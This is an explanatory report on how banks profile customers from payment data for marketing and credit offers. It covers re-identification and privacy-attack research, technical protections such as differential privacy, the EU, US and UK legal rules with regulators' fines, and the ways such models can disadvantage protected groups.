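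Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, made the same point about samples and added that a unique record stays nameless until someone links it to a named source. They also argued that de Montjoye and colleagues had coarsened the data badly, by treating shops, dates and prices separately and using fixed ranges. They recommended k-anonymity, which groups similar records until each is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, leaving an attacker a 1/k chance of picking the right one. On synthetic records modelled on nearly four million Californian hospital patients, grouping in pairs left no record that could be matched with certainty, and distorted the data less than the safest version of fixed-range coarsening.

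De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, replied that those hospital records were nothing like modern data with many details per person, and that the method fails on such data. They have a point about payments. A patient has a handful of admissions in a year, while a cardholder may make hundreds of purchases, and few people make the same purchases even for a week. To make two such records identical, a bank would have to remove much of the detail that makes them useful.

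Later work weakened the objection about sampling but did not remove it. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) modelled the risk and found that it falls only slowly as a dataset grows. Their data recorded locations, so the finding applies to payments only by analogy. The 90% figure probably overstates the share of people whom four purchases would single out in a whole country, but that share could still be large.

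Researchers have also identified a real person this way. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) used three tweets by a member of the state parliament in Victoria, Australia, to find his card in travel records released there. The paper also explains that records can reveal information about a person even when they are not unique. If five records match what an attacker knows about someone, and all five include a visit to the same clinic, the attacker learns about the visit without knowing which record is the right one, and plain k-anonymity does not prevent this.

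Banks hold the kind of outside information needed to identify people in de-identified data. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) pointed out that someone who pays by card for a few doctor's visits or prescriptions probably gives their bank enough information to find them in supposedly de-identified Australian health records.

### "Pseudonymised" and "fully anonymised"

In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the person's name, and anyone who holds the key or other suitable information can link the code back to the name. Anonymous data no longer relate to anyone identifiable. EU data protection law covers pseudonymised data but not anonymous data.

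Ostroukhov and colleagues describe each record in PRAGMA's training data as a "pseudonymised event history" and all the data as "fully anonymised". They do not explain how Revolut anonymised the records.

The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, according to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The test is whether an organisation could distinguish a person from others, and so treat them differently, by means it is reasonably likely to use. For the data to count as anonymous, the risk of this must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. A contractor working on a bank's behalf has to judge the risk as though it were the bank.

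The draft tests whether anyone can isolate one person's record, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. If any of these is possible, the data need further analysis. Detailed records of individuals carry the most risk, and PRAGMA's long event histories, timed to the second, are very detailed even though amounts are grouped into ranges. Unusual people are the easiest to recognise, and Revolut's researchers deliberately kept unusual records to preserve the full variety of customers.

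Revolut also needs its original accounts to run a bank. Anyone inside the company with access to both the accounts and the training records could, in principle, match a record to an account by its sequence of payments. Strictly separating teams and deleting the link between codes and accounts might make this unlikely. Without details of such safeguards, "pseudonymised" is the safer description of the data in Revolut's hands, and "fully anonymised" is unsupported.

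The EDPB took comments on its draft until 30 October 2026, so the text may change. The legal definition of personal data looks more settled. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that EU governments agreed in October to keep the existing definition during their current reform of the law and to add standards for pseudonymisation.

### What can leak from a trained model?

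Some traces of training data remain in a model after the data is deleted. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to discover whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Some of these attacks need only the model's outputs, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of such attacks, notes that they are stronger when the attacker can also see the model's weights or internal calculations. Learning that someone was in Revolut's training set reveals little more than that they are a customer, but learning that they were in a training set made up only of people in arrears would reveal that they had fallen behind on a debt.

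Published privacy tests on embeddings come mostly from medicine. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) tested models trained on heart recordings. For models trained to compare pairs of recordings, a simple comparison of embeddings identified everyone in the training set in the smallest patient groups, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Models trained to fill in hidden parts of the data, as PRAGMA is, often revealed less through their embeddings and more through how accurately they restored the hidden parts. On one dataset, attacks on their embeddings did no better than guessing. If the pattern holds for payments, Revolut would need to guard PRAGMA's restored values more closely than its embeddings, though its set of 26 million records is also far larger than the medical ones and probably harder to attack.

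The more serious worry for customers is attribute inference, in which an attacker uses an embedding to predict a trait it was not meant to contain. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested this on five brain-scan models, none of which had been trained to recognise sex. A simple classifier recovered sex from their embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 68% to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models that revealed most about sex were not always the ones that made it easiest to match two scans of the same person, so a bank's embeddings could pass a re-identification test and still reveal customers' traits.

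Such a result needs to be compared with a baseline. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that an attacker can guess some traits from population rates alone, so the test should measure what the embedding adds. If 5% of customers have diabetes, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right 95% of the time but reveals nothing about who has it. A bank could run this check on its own embeddings with a few thousand customers whose sex or age it already knows.

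### Where the data go next

Banks also use profiles outside their own apps. To reach customers on a social network, an advertiser can upload a list of their email addresses or phone numbers, usually after hashing them, which turns each one into a fixed string of characters. The platform hashes its own users' details in the same way and looks for matches. Hashing hides an address from anyone who doesn't already have it, but the same address always produces the same string, so the platform can use the string as a pseudonym for the customer. Similarly, under the EDPB's draft, an advertising firm identifies people when it follows them across websites by a code derived from their devices.

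The list itself can disclose information about the people on it. If Ana abandoned a loan application and her bank uploads a list of everyone who did so, the platform can connect her account to that group, particularly if the list has a revealing name. Many platforms will also look for other users who resemble the people on a list, which extends the bank's selection to people who have never been its customers.

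Some banks now sell advertising. JPMorgan Chase launched Chase Media Solutions in April 2024 to let brands reach its roughly 80 million customers with offers based on their spending. The brands don't need to receive any customer's records, which is an advantage over selling the data. But a customer's response to an offer can still reveal information. If a coffee chain pays to send an offer to a rival's customers and Ana redeems it, the chain can infer that she bought coffee from the rival.

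Data brokers use similar categories. In December 2013, staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee published a review of the industry that listed marketing segments with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It", "Credit Crunched: City Families" and "Retiring on Empty: Singles". Brokers build such segments from many sources, including public records, surveys and purchases, so the names alone do not show that any bank supplied the data. A bank would have little need to buy a list of people in difficulty, since its own records of late payments and overdrafts are far more accurate.

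### What do technical protections achieve?

A bank can delete payments to clinics, churches, political parties and betting sites before training a model, but Berke and colleagues' results suggest that this would probably protect information about health and habits much better than information about sex or race. In their data, a few products were strongly linked to habits. Buying rolling papers multiplied the odds that someone in the household used marijuana by more than 30, and buying ashtrays and cigarette cases multiplied the odds that someone smoked by more than 12. Sex and race were weakly linked to a great many product categories, such as pickles, which white customers were more likely to buy. A random 15% of categories was enough to predict sex with an AUC above 0.8. Deleting payments may reduce accuracy only slightly in marketing, since PayPal's researchers found that adding payment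 data sometimes made their ranking of offers worse.

Combining transactions into monthly totals by category hides the exact shops and dates that made people easy to single out. Totals can still be useful, as BBVA's researchers grouped customers well using only 70 yearly totals. However, a yearly total for betting reveals that a customer gambles as clearly as a list of bets would.

**Differential privacy.** This method adds random noise so that no single person's data can change the result much. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S,

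P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and more noise. For a simple count of customers, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε:

| ε | Most that one person can multiply the probability of any result | Typical error in a count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 14 customers |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 customers |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 0.2 customers |

With ε at 0.1, an error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 20,000 customers, but it makes a count of 20 unreliable. Small groups therefore lose the most accuracy, and the bank's models may already serve them poorly. Repeated releases add up, so a weekly count with ε at 0.1 uses a total of 5.2 over a year. The guarantee is also much weaker if it protects a single payment rather than a customer's whole history.

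Engineers can restrict how much each customer influences a model during training and add noise to the updates. This puts a firm limit on membership inference, which means working out whether a person's data was used in training. With the privacy parameter ε at 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no attack can correctly identify more than about 2.7% of the people in the training data. With ε at 8, the limit is too loose to guarantee much, although real attacks may succeed far less often than it allows.

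Differential privacy does not stop the bank from drawing conclusions about Ana. A model trained with strong noise can still learn that certain purchases tend to precede a birth, because that pattern doesn't depend on any one customer. The bank can then apply the model to Ana's actual payments.

In **federated learning**, several banks, or many phones, each train a model on their own data and send only the updates to a central server, which combines them. The updates can still leak information about the data, as the survey's finding about visible internal calculations implies, so engineers often add noise to them too. The combined model can be less accurate when the participants' customers differ widely. The technique suits banks that want to detect fraud together without pooling their records. It offers Ana little protection from her own bank, which already has all her payments.

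## When may a bank profile its customers for marketing?

Technical protections do little to shield Ana from her own bank, so the law sets most of the limits on how it may use her payment data. The main EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances, health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. Propensity scores and customer segments normally count as profiling. The GDPR allows profiling for marketing if the bank has a legal basis for it. Stricter rules apply if the profile touches on matters such as health, if the customer objects, or if a computer alone makes an important decision.

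### Finding a legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data, and for marketing a bank will usually consider contract, legitimate interest or consent. Contract is the narrowest of the three. It allows the bank to process the details of Ana's rent payment because she has asked it to pay her rent. In a 2023 ruling on Meta's use of Facebook data, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this basis covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract, even if other processing is useful or mentioned in the terms. A bank can run a current account without ranking loans for its holder, so contract will rarely justify marketing.

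Legitimate interest is more flexible. The bank must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the customer's interests and rights must not outweigh it. According to the GDPR's preamble, direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, so disputes are usually about the second and third conditions. Under EU regulators' guidelines, the balance between the bank's and the customer's interests depends on how detailed and complete the profile is, how it affects the customer, and what safeguards the bank has against error and discrimination. Customers' reasonable expectations also count.

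A bank can argue fairly easily that it passes this test when it suggests a savings account to everyone with more than €10,000 in a current account, because it uses one fact about each customer and the suggestion would surprise few of them. This is much harder to argue when the bank computes offers from thousands of events per customer, as a model like PRAGMA allows.

The third option is consent, which must be specific, informed and freely given through a clear action, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The Court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Consent is the bank's strongest legal basis, but many customers never respond to the request. Without it, the bank must also show that marketing is compatible with its original purpose for collecting the data. In Ana's case, that purpose was to make her payments.

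### Isybank and the meaning of profiling

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, applied these rules to a case involving about 2.4 million bank customers in its *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026). Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, had decided to move its "mainly digital" customers to Isybank, its new, wholly owned digital bank without branches. It transferred 275,000 of them on 16 October 2023 and planned to move about 2.1 million more on 18 March 2024. Customers complained that nobody had asked for their consent, and a consumer association passed on complaints from hundreds of others.

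The bank selected customers who met all of these criteria:

- In the previous 12 months, they had carried out transactions only through digital channels, or had made at most 10 in a branch and at least as many digitally. Withdrawals and deposits at cash machines did not count as branch transactions.
- They were no older than 65.
- They held no investments or insurance with the bank, apart from payment protection and fire policies.
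- They had less than €100,000 with the bank.
- They were not minors or under legal guardianship, and no court had seized their assets.

Intesa argued that this was not profiling, because profiling requires automated processing. According to the bank, working groups of staff had chosen objective criteria and refined them over several rounds, and the bank had then only extracted the matching customers from its database, which it called classification. Intesa also said it had no marketing purpose. It asked customers for consent before profiling them for personalised offers, but here it was only deciding which accounts to transfer.

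The bank's other main argument relied on Italian banking law, which allows a bank to transfer a whole block of contracts without each customer's consent. Intesa said this freedom would be worthless if customers could block the selection that had to come first. It also argued that if the selection did count as profiling, legitimate interest provided a legal basis for it.

The Garante rejected the distinction between classification and profiling. People had written the criteria, but the bank applied them to its customer records, and with so many customers it could only have done so automatically. This produced an assessment of each person's "digital propensity", based partly on a year of their behaviour. Such an assessment can count as profiling even if it has no marketing purpose.

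The authority also distinguished the case from earlier transfers it had allowed, in which banks handed over the customers of a particular branch or a block of bad loans without evaluating anyone's characteristics. Bad loans are a less clear-cut example, since a loan goes bad because of something the borrower did or failed to do. But an overdue debt is still a fact about the contract, while a bank has to infer that a customer prefers apps.

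The selection therefore needed its own legal basis. The authority accepted that legitimate interest covered passing customers' data to Isybank, and that it can in principle cover profiling too. Intesa lost because it had neither shown that the profiling was necessary nor properly weighed the customers' interests. In its written assessment, Intesa asserted that the processing would help the transfer run smoothly and did not appear to harm customers, which the authority called tautological. Intesa also wrote that customers would expect the processing because of their relationship with the bank, but it offered no evidence.

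Transferred customers could use Isybank only through a smartphone, at least at first, and had no branch to turn to. They had to give their new account numbers to anyone who paid them, and they lost services such as cheque books and virtual cards. Italy's competition authority intervened in late 2023, and the bank then had to ask the second group for express consent. Only 76,000 of the 2.1 million, or 3.6%, agreed to move.

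The Garante treated that figure as clear confirmation that the bank had ignored its customers' expectations. The figure is weaker evidence than that, because most people ignore most messages from their bank, including those about changes they would not mind. But the bank's original procedure relied on the same inertia, since it would have moved anyone who did not object by a deadline.

Intesa also failed to tell customers enough. Its privacy notice mentioned profiling only for marketing, and did not explain how the bank had selected people for the transfer. The bank sent the message about the transfer to the archive section of the app without a push notification, starting on 28 June 2023, when many Italians were about to go on holiday.

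The authority concluded that only informed consent could have justified the profiling in this case, and fined Intesa €17,628,000, about €7 for each customer selected. It took into account that the bank had cooperated, had used no special category data and had broken the law unintentionally, because it misunderstood profiling. It ordered no further changes because the transfer was over.

The case concerned a corporate reorganisation, but its interpretation of profiling also applies to marketing. A bank that queries its records for customers who log in often and have no investments is profiling them, even if a person wrote the query. Such campaigns may not always need consent, though. An email about a savings account affects a customer far less than a compulsory move to another bank, so a well-documented balancing test could favour the bank.

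Regulators had taken a stricter view of marketing itself. In July 2022, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony announced a €900,000 fine against a bank that had analysed current and former customers' data without their consent. The bank wanted to find people inclined towards digital services and contact them electronically. It looked at how much they spent in app stores, how often they used statement printers, and how much they transferred online rather than in a branch, and compared the results with data from a credit reporting agency. The authority held that customers would not expect a bank to analyse its records on this scale for advertising, and that legitimate interest could not justify it. The bank had informed most of the customers, but this did not replace their consent.

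### When the bank calls profiling part of the service

Openbank, an online bank in Spain, relied on contract instead. Holzhofer (2026) summarises the case in *1,20 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Openbank*. The bank automatically sorted customers' payments into spending categories. One customer asked it to switch this off for him and complained when it refused. The Dutch data protection authority brought in its Spanish counterpart, which published the case on 17 November 2026 as file PS-00321-2025.

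Openbank argued that the sorting was an inseparable part of its contract with the customer. The Spanish authority alleged a breach of Article 6 and set a fine of €1.5 million. The bank did not admit fault but paid early, which cut the fine by 20% to €1.2 million. An uncontested payment is a weaker precedent than a court judgment, but the authority's position fits the Court's ruling on Meta. Many customers like to see how much they spend on groceries, but a bank can make payments without calculating it.

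The customer objected to the sorting itself, whether or not the bank used it for advertising. This matters because marketing profiles, including BBVA's customer embeddings, are built partly from category totals. A bank that wants to keep such a feature can easily reduce the risk by letting customers turn it off.

Older Spanish cases dealt with consent. The authority fined BBVA €5 million in December 2020 and CaixaBank €6 million in January 2021, finding that each bank lacked a valid legal basis for some of its uses of customer data and had not explained them properly. Banks have fought such fines on procedural grounds, arguing that the authority may not turn a few individual complaints into an investigation of an entire privacy policy.

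Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2026, according to the business newspaper El Cronista. The authority may examine the bank's general policy if the complaints all stem from it, provided it notifies the bank of the wider investigation and gives it a real chance to respond. The authority can also order the bank to rewrite its notices and change how it collects consent, which may cost a bank with millions of customers more than the fine.

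### Sensitive data, including guesses

Article 9 of the GDPR protects special category data more strictly. These are data about health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual life, sexual orientation, and racial or ethnic origin, along with genetic data and biometric data used for identification. A bank cannot rely on contract or legitimate interest alone to use them. For marketing, that leaves explicit consent as the only realistic exception. (Testing models for bias raises the same obstacle.)

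The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. In 2022, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose sensitive data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. In 2024, it decided that the details customers enter when ordering medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and is only probably for the buyer. Ana could therefore argue that a probable inference about her health deserves the same protection as a diagnosis, even if the inference is wrong because she was collecting her mother's prescription.

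It is less clear whether the payment record itself is special category data. The online pharmacy knew which medicine the buyer had ordered, but Ana's bank does not know what she bought. On a very strict reading, every payment to a church or trade union would be special category data, and a bank would struggle to process ordinary payments lawfully. On a more practical reading, the answer depends on what the bank does with the record. Executing the payment reveals only what the payment system needs. Labelling Ana as "probably pregnant" or "regular churchgoer" to choose an offer creates the kind of information that Article 9 protects.

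Shared models make this distinction harder to maintain. In the Meta ruling, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rules apply to the whole set. Deleting sensitive payments before training would only partly separate the data, because other purchases reveal some of the same traits. The Japanese bank's decision to exclude sexual orientation from its automatic tags would be a sensible start under EU law. Its tags for medical care would need explicit consent if they revealed information about the customer's own health.

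### The right to say no

Under Article 21, a person can object to direct marketing at any time, without giving a reason. The right extends to profiling for that marketing, so if Ana objects, the bank must stop both sending her offers and computing her propensity scores for its campaigns. It cannot argue that its interests outweigh hers, as it could if she objected to, say, an internal analysis of branch use. The bank must also tell her about this right clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with her.

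After Ana objects to marketing, the bank can still use her profile to look for fraud in her payments and to assess her credit if she applies for a loan. Because marketing and these other tasks use the same embedding, the bank needs a way to record that the marketing models may not use hers.

In September 2026, BBVA's Italian business was fined €5.5 million for sending promotional messages to a customer who had refused them, Punto Informatico's *Violazione della privacy* reports. He had refused them through the app and through customer service, but they continued for seven months, from October 2025 to May 2026. The bank explained that his refusal had not reached its customer management database and that the fault had affected only him. He complained to the bank twice, and both times it missed the one-month deadline for replying. The authority also found that the bank had given out wrong information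 about how it handled the data.

The fine is large for unwanted messages to one customer, partly because the authority reasoned that a bank must make sure all its systems act on a refusal, not just record it. This could be difficult for a bank that markets through several channels and computes its scores overnight.

Separate EU privacy rules also require prior consent for marketing by email or text message. A company may message existing customers about its own similar products without consent, provided they can easily refuse. The same rules generally require consent before an app reads information from a customer's phone, unless this is necessary for a service the customer has requested.

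### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, the bank must at least let the customer ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and challenge the decision. It may use sensitive data in such decisions only under much narrower conditions.

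Two rulings have strengthened this right in credit scoring. The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reporting agency, which supplies lenders with scores that predict whether a person will pay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, neither company might have to explain the score, because the lender did not know how it worked and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

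The second case, from February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might help to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

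These rulings apply most clearly to the approval decision. The EU's data protection regulators say in their guidelines that targeted advertising usually does not affect people significantly, but may do so if it is intrusive or exploits known vulnerabilities. Their example is a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and may go further into debt.

The offer decision lies somewhere in between. If a model shows Ana only an overdraft at 35%, while a similar customer sees a loan at 8%, she could pay substantially more. But she can turn the overdraft down, and she may still be able to ask for the loan. Pre-approved lists are also difficult. By analogy with SCHUFA, a customer could argue that the real decision happened when a model left her off the list, particularly if the bank lends only to people on it. The Court has not yet extended SCHUFA to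 such lists.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

As of December 2026, the EU has not changed any of these GDPR rules. The Commission proposed revisions in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, the EU has adopted the part on artificial intelligence, but the part on data protection was still under negotiation. Member states agreed their position on the data protection part on 21 October 2026. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament should agree its own in February, and negotiations on a final text can then begin.

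The Commission proposed letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could then become the default in areas such as credit, and human review a formality. The first draft of the member states' position appeared to drop this change, and EDRi welcomed that in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse or charge for some requests from people to see their data, for instance if a request was not purely about data protection. That could make it harder for a customer to find out why she had received a particular offer.

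The member states' position would make it easier for a bank to train a model such as PRAGMA. Rudl reports that companies could train AI on personal data under legitimate interest, even without replacing names with codes, though people could still object. White adds that member states want to let companies use sensitive data for this training under new safeguards. Being allowed to train a model would not by itself allow the bank to score Ana with it. Member states would also drop the consent requirement for cookies that only measure a website's audience.

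### Notice and opt-out in the United States

US federal law focuses more on how banks share customer data than on how they use it. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires a bank to send customers a privacy notice and let them opt out before it shares their non-public information with unaffiliated companies. Exceptions include joint marketing with another financial company under a contract. The bank can analyse Ana's payments without her consent to choose its own offers, and she has no federal right to stop this. She can unsubscribe from its marketing emails, but the bank may keep computing her scores. Offers that the bank itself delivers for other brands, as with Chase Media Solutions, need not trigger the opt-out.

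Credit files are subject to the stricter Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. A lender can normally obtain someone's file only for a purpose such as a loan application. Pre-screened offers are an exception, with several conditions:

- The lender must make a firm offer, which it has to honour if the person still meets the criteria it used to select them. It can check that they do, and apply other criteria that it set in advance.
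- The credit reporting agency must leave out anyone who has opted out. An opt-out online or by phone lasts five years, and one on a signed form is permanent.
- The letter must tell the recipient about this right, and the lender must keep its selection criteria for three years.

These rules do not apply when a bank selects its own customers using only its own records, because the Act does not treat a company's information about its own dealings with a customer as a credit report. A bank can therefore send a "pre-approved" card offer to a customer who has opted out of pre-screened offers. Banks with more detailed account records also have less need for the regulated data.

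Credit reporting agencies used to sell lists of people who had just applied for a mortgage, and applicants could receive dozens of calls from rival lenders. Under an act of Congress that took effect in March 2026, an agency can pass on such a lead only if the recipient is making a firm offer and either has the applicant's consent or already has a relevant relationship with them. A bank where the applicant holds an account meets the relationship condition, so the law restricts it less than lenders with no such relationship.

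The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers affiliates, meaning companies in the same group. If Ana's bank passes information about her to its insurance company, the insurer cannot use it to market to her until she has had notice and a chance to opt out. Her opt-out lasts at least five years. The rule has exceptions, such as when she is already the insurer's customer.

The CFPB's open banking rule of October 2024 could have brought tighter limits on reuse. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the rule set out how they could send these data to other companies. A company receiving the data could collect, use and keep only what it reasonably needed for the service the customer had requested, which did not include targeted advertising, selling other products or selling the data. If Ana linked her account to a budgeting app, the app could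 not use her transactions to advertise loans to her.

Banks sued over the rule, and the CFPB began to reconsider it. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering it. Even the 2024 version did not restrict how a bank used its own records, so the budgeting app would have faced tighter limits than the bank that supplied the data. In the EU, payment law similarly stops account information services from using data for anything except the service the customer requested, but the GDPR also restricts the bank.

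California law goes further than federal law, though less so for banks. The state's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making in 2025. From January 2027, companies that already use the technology must notify people before using it for significant decisions, including lending decisions, and in many cases let them opt out. The rules exclude advertising. California's main privacy law also exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which applies to most of what a bank knows about its account holders. A separate state financial privacy law does require banks to get consent before sharing customers' data with most unaffiliated companies.

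The table compares the main positions.

| What the bank does | European Union | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks its own offers using its own records | Needs a legal basis; the customer can stop it | No consent or opt-out for the profiling |
| Uses payments to infer health for marketing | Explicit consent | No general ban, but limits on using medical information in credit decisions |
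| Lets an affiliate market with the data | Needs a legal basis; the customer can object | Notice and opt-out, with exceptions |
| Refuses a loan by computer alone | Right to human review and an explanation of the logic | Right to the main reasons for refusal |

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the absolute right to object to direct marketing. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, a bank can make automated decisions on a wider range of legal bases, including legitimate interest, if it informs customers and lets them challenge the result and ask for human intervention. Decisions that use special category data remain more tightly restricted. The Act also names direct marketing as an example of what may be a legitimate interest. It raises the maximum fine for unlawful marketing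 messages from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

British judges have taken a milder view of marketing profiles than the Italian and German regulators. In 2020, the UK's data protection regulator ordered the credit reporting agency Experian to change how it built marketing profiles of almost every adult in the country. A tribunal overturned most of the order in 2023, reasoning that the worst likely outcome for most people was a leaflet that matched their interests, and a higher tribunal dismissed the regulator's appeal in 2024. That reasoning applies less well to offers of credit, which can leave recipients in debt.

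## How can a model that never sees race or sex still treat groups differently?

Mastercard predicts for banks which cardholders will start spending in a new industry, so that the banks can tailor their offers. It keeps race, sex and age out of these models, according to *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), the Alan Turing Institute's report on a workshop it held with the company. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness. Ascarza and Israeli (2022) warn in *Eliminating unintended bias in personalized policies using bias-eliminating adapted trees (BEAT)* that personalised targeting can still pick out certain protected groups disproportionately.

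A model that never sees race or sex can still treat groups differently for five main reasons. Other data can stand in for race or sex, past campaigns can distort the training data, and people the bank never contacts have no chance to respond. Some groups also have thinner records, and ranking customers by expected profit can favour one group over another.

### Proxies

Training rewards a model for using anything that improves its predictions. Suppose women at a bank tend to have lower credit limits than men because they earned less when they opened their accounts. A card model that uses the credit limit will then partly separate women from men, even though it has no data on sex.

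Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, measured this leakage by trying to predict the sex of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan from their other data. Their models reached an AUC of up to 0.65 and performed best when the data included age and marital status. Among the financial data, the credit limit and the latest bill were the strongest predictors.

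An AUC of 0.65 is modest, but even a small difference in scores between groups can produce a large imbalance at the top of a ranking. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of men and women, and its marketing score happens to separate them with an AUC of 0.65. If each sex's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, about 73% of the customers in the top tenth will be of one sex.

How well customer data predict traits such as age and sex varies a great deal. Participants in the Mastercard workshop predicted whether synthetic customers were over 40 with 72.13% accuracy. This was barely better than the 72.09% they would have scored by always guessing the larger age group, although the Alan Turing Institute report describes a strong dependency. Their accuracy for sex was 59.6%, compared with 55.6% for guessing. These customers had only 20 features each, and the much richer Amazon purchase histories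 in Berke and colleagues' study predicted sex far more reliably.

### What past campaigns teach a model

David and Elena, two invented customers of the same bank, are equally creditworthy, and either would bring the bank €200 in profit by taking its new card. Sending a letter about the card costs €5. The bank writes to a customer if the expected value is positive:

value of a letter = probability of response × €200 − €5

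The bank's model predicts a 4% chance that David will respond and a 2% chance that Elena will. His letter is worth €8 − €5 = €3 and hers €4 − €5 = −€1, so only David gets one.

The difference comes entirely from an earlier campaign. The bank has 10,000 customers like David and 10,000 like Elena. It wrote to 4,000 of the customers like David and 2,000 of those like Elena, and 10% of the recipients in each group took the card. The training data had one row per customer but did not record who had received a letter, so customers who had not received one were counted as not wanting the card.

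| | Customers like David | Customers like Elena |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the first campaign | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Cards taken | 400 | 200 |
| Predicted response | 4% | 2% |
| Letters in the second campaign | 10,000 | 0 |
| Cards taken | 1,000 | 0 |
| Response rate in the new data | 10% | 0% |

The second campaign seems to confirm the model's predictions. If the bank retrains on the new data alone, the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 10. If it pools both campaigns, the predictions are 7% and 1%, and Elena still gets no letter. The bank also loses money, because a letter to anyone in either set is really worth €15.

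If the bank had recorded who received letters and trained only on those people, the model would have predicted 10% for both sets, and Elena would have received a letter in the second campaign. Without that record, the bank can discover its mistake only by writing to some people like her despite their low predictions.

Lenders face the same problem with repayment, because they learn whether someone repays only if they grant the loan. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that a lender that never tests applicants below its cut-off by lending to them can end up with a cut-off that is too high, and so approve too few people from minority groups. Such tests cost money, because some of these applicants will default.

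*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows mathematically that naive ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness. The paper's own method predicts these outcomes and estimates how far the predictions distort the measure of fairness. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a system given every outcome.

A system can also start out fair and become less so. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lender that approves two groups at equal rates when it launches its model. Rejected applicants apply to other lenders, each application is recorded on their credit files, and their scores fall. If one group began with lower scores, the gap between the groups can widen with every round.

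### Thin and noisy records

A model also makes worse predictions about people whose records hold little useful information. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used the credit reports of 50 million Americans to study mortgage applicants. Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so the researchers checked how those applicants repaid other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. The accuracy of a widely used credit score, measured by AUC, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

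About half of the gap came from the credit files themselves. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few accounts, past defaults or no mortgage, and the score was less accurate for anyone with such a file. Its AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Training a separate model for each group barely changed the gap, and giving smaller groups more weight in training didn't help either, which suggests that the gap didn't arise mainly because scoring models fit the majority best.

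Noise can cost a good customer an offer. A sensible lender gives a noisy score less weight and relies more on what it knows about the average customer. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average, where w = 1 / (1 + noise variance / variance of true creditworthiness)

Suppose the average is 600, the bank sends offers to people with an estimate above 650, and two customers both score 700. If w is 0.8 for the first customer, the estimate is 600 + 0.8 × 100 = 680, and the bank sends an offer. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If only the second customer belongs to a minority group and nothing else differs, w falls to about 0.45 for that customer. The estimate is then 645, and the bank sends no offer.

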